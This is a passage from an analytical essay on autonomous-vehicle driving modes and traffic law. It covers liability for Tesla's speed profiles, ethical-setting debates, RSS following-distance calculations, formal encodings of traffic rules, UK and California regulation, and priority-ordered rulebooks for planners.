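To show that a profile causes violations, someone would need to compare profiles on the same roads at the same times. Counting the violations of drivers who choose Mad Max wouldn't be enough, because those drivers may also use faster roads, be in more of a hurry and intervene less. A better test would be to send the same car around a fixed route many times in each profile, with a trained driver who intervenes by the same rule each time. Tesla or NHTSA could do this fairly cheaply for speeding, which is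 common enough to measure.

Deaths are much too rare for such a comparison. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles. If a profile doubled that rate, we would expect two deaths over 74 million miles instead of one, and nobody could distinguish that difference from chance.

### Who answers for the chosen mode

In the United States, police hold the supervising driver responsible for traffic violations. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* describes a 2026 stop in Parker, Colorado, where officers had caught a Tesla doing 64 miles per hour in a 45 zone. The driver gave the excuse quoted in the title, and the police replied, "Driver assistance technology does not replace the driver."

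Drivers can't excuse themselves by saying the car was driving, whichever profile it was in. Tesla tells owners in the manual that they are driving at all times, and NHTSA said the same about the Mad Max profile when it asked Tesla for information. Drivers who deliberately choose a fast profile also have a harder time claiming surprise. That claim is stronger when the car runs a red light after coming to a complete stop, because no profile would lead the driver to expect that.

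Manufacturers remain responsible even when drivers are responsible too. Tesla had to answer to the regulator for rolling stops even though drivers had switched them on. Civil courts can also divide responsibility between the two. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. That case was about how Tesla designed and marketed Autopilot, and did not involve a speed profile.

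Sometimes the driver overrides the system. A Tesla in Texas crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Without a record of the pedal being pressed, investigators could easily have blamed the software.

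None of this works for a robotaxi. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla put into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. A passenger can't usefully supervise it, so responsibility has to move to whoever runs or built it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car prompts them to and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. When there is no user-in-charge,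 as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator also has duties.

Suppose an authorised car offers a "Hurry" mode, a passenger selects it, and the car speeds. The company would be responsible for the speeding, because it included the mode in a system it had promised would drive legally. If the same person were using a supervised system such as FSD, they would be the driver and could get the ticket. The government plans to bring the full regulatory system into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has ruled on how it applies to a mode that a passenger chose.

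If drivers pay the fines, a manufacturer can use a fast mode to sell cars and bear little of the cost, at least until a recall or lawsuit. If the manufacturer is responsible for every mode, it has good reason to remove the worst ones. But it may also become so cautious that its cars obstruct traffic, and the regulator would have to watch for that.

### Time for the driver, danger for everyone else

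Fining the driver leaves open whether anyone should offer the choice. Over five miles, driving at 64 miles per hour instead of 45 saves about two minutes. It also roughly doubles the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. The driver gets all the time saved but shares the extra danger with other road users, who had no say in the choice.

Koopman and Widen argue that a fall in total harm does not justify shifting harm onto a particular group. They cite Noah Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall. In their own example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death involves an automated car rolling through a stop sign. They expect the public to reject such outcomes. The European Commission's 2020 ethics report likewise recommends that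 no category of road user face more risk, even if total risk falls.

A strict version of this rule would forbid some large improvements, and the people in cars whose lives they would save might reasonably object. But the rule is more convincing when applied to a driving mode than to automation in general, because the same car can drive in Chill instead of Mad Max. The time saved is the only benefit that could justify Mad Max's extra danger to pedestrians.

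### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor propose giving passengers even more control, through a dial that sets whom the car protects in a crash where it can't avoid harming someone. The car favours its passengers at one end of the dial, favours people outside at the other, and treats everyone equally in the middle.

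Let k be the weight on the passenger's life, from 0 to 1, and 1 − k the weight on a pedestrian's. The car then chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest value of

k × (passenger's chance of death) + (1 − k) × (pedestrian's chance of death)

Suppose swerving into a wall gives the passenger a 10% chance of dying, and carrying on gives the pedestrian a 30% chance. If the passenger's life has weight k and the pedestrian's has weight 1 − k, swerving scores 0.1k and carrying on scores 0.3(1 − k). The car chooses the lower score, so it swerves whenever k is below 0.75. At 0.75, the passenger's life counts three times as much as the pedestrian's.

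The argument for the knob depends partly on how the law treats emergencies. Many legal systems excuse people who harm someone else to save their own lives. A programmer who decides in advance to protect the customer by harming a stranger is not in danger, so would find it harder to use that defence. Contissa and colleagues therefore want the passenger to make the choice and the manufacturer only to carry it out.

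But the passenger isn't in an emergency when turning the knob either. Someone who sets k to 0.9 at home, with plenty of time to think, is planning to put strangers at risk. The law excuses a frightened driver partly because the driver had no time to think. The knob does make it clear who chose, which is a reason to hold the passenger responsible rather than excuse them.

In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller object that personal settings would leave nearly everyone worse off. They describe the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone would do better if nobody acted selfishly.

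For example, two car owners, Anna and Ben, each have a yearly risk of death of 10 in 100,000 if both choose the impartial setting. A selfish setting lowers its owner's risk by 2 in 100,000 and raises the other's by 3 in 100,000.

| | Ben impartial | Ben selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Anna impartial | Anna 10, Ben 10 | Anna 13, Ben 8 |
| Anna selfish | Anna 8, Ben 13 | Anna 11, Ben 11 |

Choosing the selfish setting cuts Anna's risk from 10 to 8 if Ben's setting is impartial, and from 13 to 11 if his is selfish. Ben faces the same choice, so both choose the selfish setting and each faces a risk of 11. A mandatory impartial setting would lower the risk to 10 for both of them.

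The result depends on the numbers. If a selfish setting helped its owner by 3 and harmed the other person by 2, two selfish owners would each end up at 9, better off than if both were impartial, and there would be no dilemma. Gogoll and Müller's argument therefore works only if selfish settings do more harm than good overall. That is plausible when a car protects one passenger by driving into a group, but nobody has measured it in traffic.

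The game also leaves out people without cars. Suppose a pedestrian also starts at 10, and each selfish car adds 2. With both cars selfish, the pedestrian's risk rises to 14, while Anna's and Ben's fall to 9. Both owners would gladly agree to this. A limit on selfish settings is therefore justified even where there is no prisoner's dilemma, because the added risk falls on people who have no say in the settings.

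The best argument against a mandatory setting is that it could discourage people from buying automated cars. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports surveys in which people approved of cars with an impartial setting, which sacrifices passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that always protect passengers. They were also less willing to buy a car if the government required the impartial setting. If automated cars are much safer than human drivers, a rule that discourages buyers could cause more deaths than it prevents. However, answers about hypothetical crashes are weak evidence of what people will buy, and few car buyers study how a car behaves in a crash.

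Another option is to charge owners a higher insurance premium for the selfish setting. In the table, that setting is worth 2 to Anna whatever Ben does, so she would change her choice if the extra premium mattered more to her than that. But a wealthy owner could pay it and keep the setting, and the premium wouldn't protect the pedestrian.

On balance, Gogoll and Müller have the better argument about trade-offs between passengers and strangers, but that argument doesn't require every setting to be the same for everyone. A preference for gentle braking or fewer lane changes usually imposes little on others, and there is no good reason to forbid it.

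A knob for unavoidable crashes may never matter much in practice, because such crashes are rare and a car's software usually lacks the probabilities in the formula. Koopman and Widen note that Germany's ethics commission ruled out software that decides which particular road users to harm in an unavoidable crash. Speed profiles are already on sale and affect third parties on every trip, yet they have attracted much less attention from philosophers.

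### Limits, records and places

A permitted range can keep the harmless choices and remove the others. The rolling-stop recall let drivers keep their profiles but removed the option to roll through stop signs. A regulator could set such limits in advance by requiring every profile to keep the same minimum distance from pedestrians and the same maximum speed near them, while still letting the driver choose how often to change lanes on a motorway. This is the same idea as setting separate risk bounds for separate harms.

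Manufacturers know their systems best and can change a limit with an overnight update, but competing for impatient customers gives them a reason to allow riskier driving. A regulator doesn't have that conflict, though it moves slowly and depends on the manufacturer for data. A sensible division is for the regulator to limit the danger to third parties and for the manufacturer to choose the modes within those limits. Limits on speed and distance are much easier to check than a limit on deaths.

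Enforcing any limit requires records. A car should log each change of profile, with the time, place, detected speed limit, and whether a person or the software made the change. A crash report should state which profile was active. NHTSA could collect the active profile by adding one item to the list of facts it asks manufacturers for.

The public should also be able to see some of this data. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* on US crashes in which records listed one of Tesla's systems as active, and on how redactions limit what outsiders can learn from those records. Publishing the profile and speed would reveal little about the people involved. A full location history would reveal a great deal, so the car could delete it after a short time unless there was a crash.

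Locking the settings in certain places would deal with the most obvious dangers. Near a school, the car could switch to its most cautious profile and ignore the driver's choice until it leaves the zone. Many cities already require rental scooters to slow down automatically in certain areas. The car has to start slowing before it reaches the zone, because slowing gently from 45 to 20 miles per hour at 1.5 m/s² takes about 110 metres.

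A lock works reliably only if the car has correct information. School zones often apply only at certain hours, maps go out of date, and cameras misread signs. When the map and the camera disagree, the car should usually take the lower limit, but slowing on a motorway for a school zone that doesn't exist could cause a crash. Engineers would have to test the lock both when the car misses a real zone and when it detects a false one. In a car with pedals, the driver could still override the lock by pressing the accelerator, and the log should record that as the driver's decision.

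## Why "obey traffic law" does not tell a vehicle how to drive

A speed limit is easy to build into a car because it is a number, but much of traffic law is less exact. It is meant for people, who can ask what a rule is for, follow a police officer's gesture, and explain themselves to a judge afterwards. An engineer told to make a car "obey traffic law" therefore doesn't yet have a specification. Rules conflict, many of their terms are vague, people directing traffic can override them, and a car can comply with every specific rule and still hit someone.

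### Rules that conflict

Suppose an illegally parked van blocks the lane, and the center line is solid. A car can break a rule by crossing the line, or it can wait and perhaps hold up everyone behind it until the van's driver comes back. The self-driving car in the Singapore video, shown at Humphrey and colleagues' workshop, faced this kind of problem.

Some traffic codes include exceptions for such cases. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider a code that bans crossing into the opposing lane except to avoid a hazard or obstruction. They think a car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and go round it when that is reasonably safe. The exception resolves the conflict, but the software then has to recognize an obstruction. From behind, a parked van looks much like a van waiting at a red light, and a car that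 mistakes the waiting van for a parked one will pull out past a queue into oncoming traffic.

The answer can also differ between US states, because each has its own traffic code, adapted from a model text called the Uniform Vehicle Code. The model code sometimes specifies which rule takes priority. For example, it bans stopping in an intersection or on a crosswalk, but allows it "when necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic". Where a code doesn't set a priority, the vehicle's designer has to choose one.

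### Vague terms

The Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to keep a "reasonable and prudent" distance from the vehicle ahead, drive at a speed that is reasonable and prudent for the conditions, and stay in one lane "as nearly as practicable". A jury can decide after a crash whether a driver met these standards, but an autonomous vehicle's planning software needs numerical values for them before every move.

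Courts have clarified a few vague traffic rules. In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court wrote that a driver commits no offence by leaving the lane to some degree if it is prudent to do so to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. Other rulings are strict, such as a Florida court's decision that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a police stop. But as D'Amato and colleagues point out, a state court's ruling holds only in that state, and very few traffic violations reach an appeal. An engineer will therefore find no ruling on most vague terms.

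### Putting a number on a safe distance

The best-known attempt to define a safe following distance is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. RSS asks how far back a car must be to avoid a collision if the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The minimum gap is

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

where

- d is the gap in metres (or zero, if the formula gives a negative number)
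- v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car
- t is the rear car's reaction time
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b is the least it will brake afterwards
- B is the most the front car might brake

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance. The last is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car keeps moving while it brakes.

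Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If the rear car takes 1 second to react and brakes at 4 m/s², the gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², the gap is 22 metres.

| Reaction time | Rear car's braking | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 m/s² | 56.5 metres | 2.8 |
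| 0.5 seconds | 4 m/s² | 40.4 metres | 2.0 |
| 1 second | 6 m/s² | 36.3 metres | 1.8 |
| 0.5 seconds | 6 m/s² | 22 metres | 1.1 |

The Uniform Vehicle Code specifies none of these values, so whoever picks them is choosing a risk setting. If every car is 5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour at the longest gap in the table and 2,670 at the shortest. But if a car keeping the 22-metre gap turns out to need a full second to react and brakes at only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, then in the formula's worst case it hits the car in front at a closing speed of about 15 metres per second (55 km/h).

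A manufacturer can measure its own car's reaction time and brakes, but it has to guess B, which depends on a stranger's car. Courts can't supply all of these values either. One respondent to a British consultation, summarized in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), said that courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable reaction time for a human driver. With that figure and braking of 4 m/s², the gap is about 77 metres, nearly twice the two-second gap that British drivers learn to leave.

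The formula is also a choice. D'Amato and colleagues say that the RSS distance is considerably greater than the law requires, because RSS guarantees that the car will avoid a collision, while the law requires only reasonable care. A larger gap can also be less safe, since a car that has to keep a very wide margin from everyone may have to rule out a swerve that would have prevented a crash.

### Exceptions and people who give directions

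On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents that led to the ban. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. On Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers running a traffic break, in which patrol vehicles slow all the traffic behind them.

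No sign or lane marking prohibits overtaking during a traffic break. The restriction lasts a few minutes, and drivers must infer it from the patrol vehicles' movements. A construction closure is also temporary, but it usually has cones and signs, so the cars on Highway 101 may have had the right rule and failed to detect that it applied. If so, better wording in the specification wouldn't fix the problem. Waymo said that the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions. The company must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return to the freeways.

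One solution is to send the car temporary rules as data. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let local emergency officials declare a temporary no-entry zone electronically. The manufacturer then has two minutes to tell its cars to leave. This works well for a large fire, but it won't help when one officer at a junction waves a car through a red light.

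Drivers often make way for ambulances by doing something that would normally be illegal. PoliticsHome's *Law Commissions open consultation into new rules for UK's self-driving future* reports that Britain's law-reform bodies asked whether a self-driving car should do the same, for example by driving onto the pavement or over a white line. If so, someone has to specify how far onto the pavement it may go, how slowly it must move, and how small the chance must be that someone is standing there.

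Other exceptions come from the courts. In *People v. Morris*, a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". An engineer who read only the speed rules would miss this exception.

### Lawful driving that hurts someone

A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a two-lane road with a double yellow line when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 19 metres to stop. If it stays in its lane, it obeys the rule against crossing the line but hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. If the opposite lane is empty, it could cross the line and miss them.

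D'Amato and colleagues use a similar example, and they wouldn't call staying in the lane fully lawful. The Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to take "due care" to avoid hitting pedestrians, regardless of its other provisions. Under California's jury instructions, ordinary care can include swerving as well as braking. On this view, the car that stays in its lane follows the specific rule but violates the general duty. This describes the law better than a list of rules does, but it makes the engineer's job harder because whether an action is lawful now depends on "due care", which is as vague as "safe distance".

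### Writing traffic codes in logic

Some researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity by rewriting traffic rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Software can then check a recorded or planned trip against each rule. Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but is poorly suited to durations, as *TR2MTL* (2024) notes. Metric temporal logic can also express time limits such as "within 3 seconds".

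In words, a safe-distance rule might look like this:

always (if car c is ahead in the same lane, and c has not cut in during the last 3 seconds, then the gap to c is at least d)

Anyone who writes such a formula has to interpret almost every part of it. They have to decide whether a car that straddles two lanes is "in the same lane". The 3 seconds allow for a driver who cuts in and creates a short gap that isn't the other driver's fault, but 2 or 5 seconds would be just as defensible. And d needs its own formula, with all the parameters above.

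Matthias Althoff's group in Munich has done much of the work of formalizing traffic rules. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites the group's rules for motorways and intersections, and *TR2MTL* lists others for overtaking and following distance. These formalizations draw on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and the German traffic regulations, but cover only selected rules. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll wrote that nobody had yet produced a consistent set of machine-readable rules for even one driving domain. They wrote one for dual carriageways and evaluated it on a public dataset.

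Recorded traffic can show how often people break a rule, but the measured rate depends on how researchers encode the rule. A driver who stays two seconds behind another car at 20 metres per second leaves a gap of 40 metres. That violates the rule if the required gap d is 56.5 metres and satisfies it if d is 22 metres. If everyone drove like this, the measured violation rate would be 100% under the first encoding and 0% under the second. Anyone who compares a self-driving car's violations with those of human drivers therefore needs to use the same encoding for both, and should report how much the comparison changes with other reasonable values of d.

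Encoding rules also helps find conflicts between them before a car encounters one. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and clocks, and running several together. For example, one rule might forbid crossing a solid line while another requires a car to clear the lane for an ambulance within 10 seconds. On a narrow road, the combined model reaches a state in which every move breaks a rule. D'Amato and colleagues cite an earlier prototype, from 1991, meant to check a new Dutch traffic code for completeness and for consistency with the old one. Such a check can find a conflict, but a person still has to decide which rule should take priority.

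### Translation by language models

Encoding rules by hand is slow, and each country has its own traffic code. *TR2MTL* uses a large language model to translate traffic rules from ordinary language into metric temporal logic. The 2025 survey also cites a system by Cai and colleagues that uses a language model to look up and reason about traffic regulations when it makes driving decisions.

A formula stays the same until someone changes it, so lawyers and engineers can review it before any car uses it. A model that interprets the law during the trip can respond to a situation that nobody encoded, but it may interpret the same rule differently in similar situations, and nobody can check its interpretation in advance. For safety-critical rules, it is probably better to have the model draft the formulas and people approve them.

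The reviewers need to watch for formulas that are valid logic but mean something slightly different from the law. For example, "stop if a pedestrian is on the crossing" and "stop if a pedestrian is waiting to cross" differ by only one condition in logic. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but even a perfect translator can't find a number for "reasonable" in a text that doesn't contain one. It has to leave the term undefined or choose a value, and an unflagged value sets the car's risk level without anyone noticing.

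### Whether a car may break the law

Even if every traffic rule is encoded, someone has to decide whether the car may ever break one. The European Commission's expert group was open to this in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). One of its 20 recommendations, as listed in POLIS's *Regulating Driverless Cars*, was to consider revising traffic rules to make automated vehicles safer, and to investigate exceptions for vehicles that don't comply with existing rules.

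Nick Reed, a member of that group, later developed the idea with other researchers. SpaceWar's *How robots can rule roads* (2021) reports their argument that a strict ban on rule-breaking may make roads less safe. Their case studies include speeding and mounting the kerb to avoid a collision. They propose an "ethical goal function", which legislators would enact after extensive public consultation. The car would optimize that function within set boundaries, without a separate instruction for every situation.

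This amounts to letting the public choose the weights in a weighted sum, such as λ, the weight given to a loss. That would be more legitimate than leaving the choice to a manufacturer. But because a weighted sum can trade a bystander's safety for time, the boundaries would matter at least as much as the weights. A consultation would also have to explain the weights well enough for people to form a real opinion about them.

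In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit, or edge through pedestrians. A car that never edges forward could wait all evening outside a stadium, and anyone could trap it by standing in front of it. But a car that does edge forward uses the threat of a collision to make people move. The Commissions also proposed a "digital highway code" that would give developers precise answers to questions like these.

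D'Amato and colleagues think that existing law is already enough. They treat traffic law as a social contract that includes court rulings and the general duty of care, and they derive a short set of principles from it:

- The car must maintain its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may set aside a specific traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, when no lawful action would avoid it, when obeying the rule would do more harm, and when nobody else's safety margin suffers.
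- Otherwise, it must follow explicit rules, such as speed limits, even where human drivers routinely break them.
- Where a rule calls for judgement, it may choose the option that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

The exception for collisions follows the legal defence of necessity. In Florida, for instance, the defence applies only if the danger was real and imminent, the defendant did not intentionally cause it, no reasonable alternative existed, and the harm avoided outweighed the harm done.

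The planning software gives up its requirements in a fixed order, starting with passenger comfort. If someone gets too close, it gives up the required gap to that person and tries to restore it, but it never gives up the required gap to anyone else. It may break the traffic code only if it predicts a collision that it can't avoid lawfully, and its path must end with the car either obeying the code again or in a safe state.

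Under this last requirement, an automated car that encounters the pedestrian on the two-lane road must stay in its lane and brake, even though it will hit the pedestrian, if swerving would bring it too close to an oncoming car. Yet D'Amato and colleagues also say that entering someone's safety margin does not necessarily mean a collision is imminent, so the car might hit a pedestrian to spare another driver a near miss. Many people would think that the wrong choice. A strict rule does stop software from trading one person's safety for another's, and it avoids drawing more people into the crash. But the wider the margin, the more the rule protects the oncoming driver at the pedestrian's expense.

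That undermines the claim that existing law is enough. D'Amato and colleagues describe their principles as straightforward to implement, and the order of priorities is easy to implement, but the law doesn't state how large the margin should be. They say courts should judge such programming decisions by the standard of reasonableness that applies to people, which means the developer will learn whether the margin was acceptable only after someone has been hurt.

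### Discretion and licence

The main objection to any permission to break rules is that developers will apply it too broadly. If a company may decide when a rule does more harm than good, it has a commercial reason to decide that many rules do, especially rules that delay its customers. Tesla's rolling stops show that this concern is realistic, since no emergency required them.

D'Amato and colleagues largely share this concern. They argue that a developer who thinks a rule slows traffic without making anyone safer should raise it with the regulator, because this is more transparent than letting programmers choose which laws to follow. They also argue that strict compliance makes the law more powerful, since every compliant automated car slows down when legislators lower a speed limit, while many human drivers ignore the change.

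They answer the objection by keeping the exception narrow. It doesn't cover a rolling stop, because no collision is imminent. This reply is good for explicit rules but weaker for vague ones, where the car may favour "mobility" as long as the risk is not unreasonable. A developer who wants its car to drive aggressively doesn't need permission to break a rule about following distance, because it can assume a shorter reaction time and say that the car complies.

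The exception also depends on the car's predictions. If the software wrongly predicts an unavoidable collision once every 100,000 miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a day will break a traffic rule without good reason about ten times a day. A regulator should therefore require the car to record every deliberate violation and the prediction that triggered it, and compare those predictions with what happened next.

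On balance, there is a strong case for breaking a traffic rule to avoid an imminent collision but a weak one for doing so to save time. If everyone agrees that cars should be able to pass a parked van, legislators can write an exception that applies to every car. Until they do, a car that strictly obeys the law may be stuck for a while, which gives the company a good reason to ask for the exception.

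### Britain and California in late 2026

Neither Britain nor California has settled these questions. In June 2026, the Department for Transport published ten draft safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Principle 1 is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including road markings and temporary restrictions such as roadworks. Principle 8 is that they should interact safely with emergency services and respond to their instructions. The draft doesn't rank the principles or say whether a car may mount the pavement for an ambulance.

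The safety standard is that of "careful and competent human drivers". In workshops for the department, members of the public often found this phrase somewhat ambiguous. The department decided against a numerical target, partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether a company has met it. That reason is fair for deaths and injuries, but it doesn't apply to following distance, which testers can measure on a track in an afternoon. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, a transport-technology association, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions and objective metrics.

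Under the last of the ten principles, developers who use human driving data should draw it from British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules, because any car that learns from human drivers can pick up their bad habits. To select those drivers, a developer first has to define what counts as following the rules.

The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), and the principles are still in draft. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) addresses the same issues, treating road danger and interaction with emergency services as criteria for allowing driverless passenger services in London.

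California relies more on enforcement after a violation. Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car commit a moving violation have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (Covington, 2026). The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix it, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, The Washington Times (2026) reports. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, speed, location or use in bad weather.

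A fine changes the behaviour of one driver at most, whereas a software fix after a notice can change every car in the fleet. If the DMV published its decisions, developers could gradually get the precise answers that appeal courts rarely provide. But the process starts with an officer seeing a violation, and although an officer can easily spot a car running a red light, they can't tell from the roadside whether a car 22 metres behind another reacts and brakes quickly enough to justify that gap.

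## Ranking rules by priority

When a car can't obey every rule at once, its planner needs some way to decide which one to break. Take the car stuck behind the illegally parked van, with a solid line beside it. It has three options:

- It can wait 300 seconds for the van's driver to come back.
- It can cross the line with a clear view of an empty opposite lane, and spend 5 seconds over it.
- It can squeeze past inside its lane, half a metre closer to the van than the required clearance.

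Squeezing is the one option the car should never take, but a common way of programming the choice can lead to it.

### Where weights and hard constraints go wrong

Suppose an engineer uses a weighted sum that counts each missing metre of clearance as 400 seconds of delay and each second over the line as 150. Squeezing then has a penalty of 200, waiting 300 and crossing 750, so the car squeezes. If the engineer raises the penalty for each missing metre to 1,000, the penalty for squeezing rises to 500 and the car waits. But if the van's driver stays away for ten minutes, the penalty for waiting rises to 600 and the car squeezes again. However high the engineer sets the clearance penalty, a long enough delay makes the car squeeze, unless crossing has a lower penalty than squeezing.

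Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* reports this objection from Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who showed the video of the Singapore car at the 2019 workshop. Wongpiromsarn adds that combining everything into one number makes it hard to see why a robot chose what it did.

The usual alternative divides requirements into hard constraints, which the planner must satisfy, and soft ones, which it satisfies if it can. With clearance as a hard constraint, the car never squeezes past the van. This approach fails when no option satisfies all the hard constraints. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and the car can either brake and perhaps hit them or swerve and perhaps hit an oncoming car. If "no collisions" is a hard constraint, the planner finds no solution while the car is still moving. Engineers can add a fallback such as full braking, but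 the car then brakes without comparing its options, even though these are the cases where comparing them matters most.

### What a rulebook is

A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority, in which each rule scores how badly an outcome violates it. A score of zero means full compliance. No outcome counts as infeasible, so the planner can still look for the least bad one when all of them are terrible. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced rulebooks at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

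The way a rule scores violations affects what a car does when it can't avoid breaking the rule. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, slowing down doesn't improve the score of a car that has already had to speed for one second. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid someone at least hits them more slowly.

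Designers can rank one rule above another, give two rules equal rank, or leave a pair unranked. Let r(x) be the score of outcome x on rule r. Then x is at least as good as y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

Option x is at least as good as option y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some more important rule less. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, x is strictly better. An option is optimal if no other option is strictly better.

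Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a preorder. It may contain ties and leave some pairs unranked, but it never places A above B, B above C, and C above A. Censi and colleagues prove that a preorder on the rules always produces a preorder on the outcomes.

For the van, suppose that collision ranks above clearance, and clearance ranks above both the lane line and progress:

| Option | Collision | Clearance | Lane line | Progress |
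|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 seconds |
| Cross | 0 | 0 | 5 seconds | 0 |
| Squeeze | 0 | 0.5 metres | 0 | 0 |

Squeezing ranks below both waiting and crossing because both are better on clearance, which has priority over progress and the lane line. Waiting is worse than squeezing only on progress, so it ranks higher however long the delay. Crossing is worse than squeezing only on the lane line.

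The car waits if the lane-line rule ranks above progress, and crosses the line if progress ranks higher. If the designers leave the two unranked, neither option ranks above the other, so the planner may pick either.

Giving the two rules equal rank also eliminates neither option, but designers can then combine the rules into one score, such as the delay plus c times the seconds spent over the line. Crossing scores 5c and waiting scores 300, so the car crosses if c is below 60. Designers can therefore use weights, but only among rules they have ranked equally.

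Censi and colleagues tried a similar case on nuTonomy's research platform, a Renault Zoe, which had to pass a stationary vehicle. With clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When they swapped only those two rules, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

In another test, the planner received false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down before the impact. When collisions that would be the car's fault ranked above other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher impact speed. That ranking reduces the company's liability by accepting a harder crash. A regulator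 might reasonably prefer a milder crash despite the greater liability, and a rulebook at least makes the choice visible.

### Adding priorities without reversing them

Several parties can write a rulebook in stages. Censi and colleagues describe three changes that refine one:

- ranking two rules that were unranked
- merging rules of equal rank into a single score
- adding a new rule below all the existing ones

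They prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference. If waiting beat squeezing before the change, it still does afterwards.

This allows the law to fix some priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. In an example from the mathematician Konstantin Slutsky, reported by Iowa State University, the law puts "avoid harming humans or property" first but doesn't rank staying in the lane against staying away from the kerb. Each manufacturer can rank those two, as long as both stay below the legal priority. In the van case, if the law ranks collision above clearance and clearance above the other two rules, one company can sell a car that waits and another can sell a car that crosses, but neither can sell one that squeezes.

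The guarantee doesn't cover a new rule inserted near the top of the ranking, which can reverse existing preferences. Censi and colleagues propose a base rulebook for rules that hold everywhere, with regional ones for matters such as which side of the road to drive on. A rule about the side of the road would be useless if it ranked below passenger comfort, so it has to go near the top. Whoever writes the base rulebook should therefore reserve a place for such rules. For example, they could include a high-ranking rule "keep to the correct side" and let each country define which side is correct.

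### From minimum-violation planning to rulebooks

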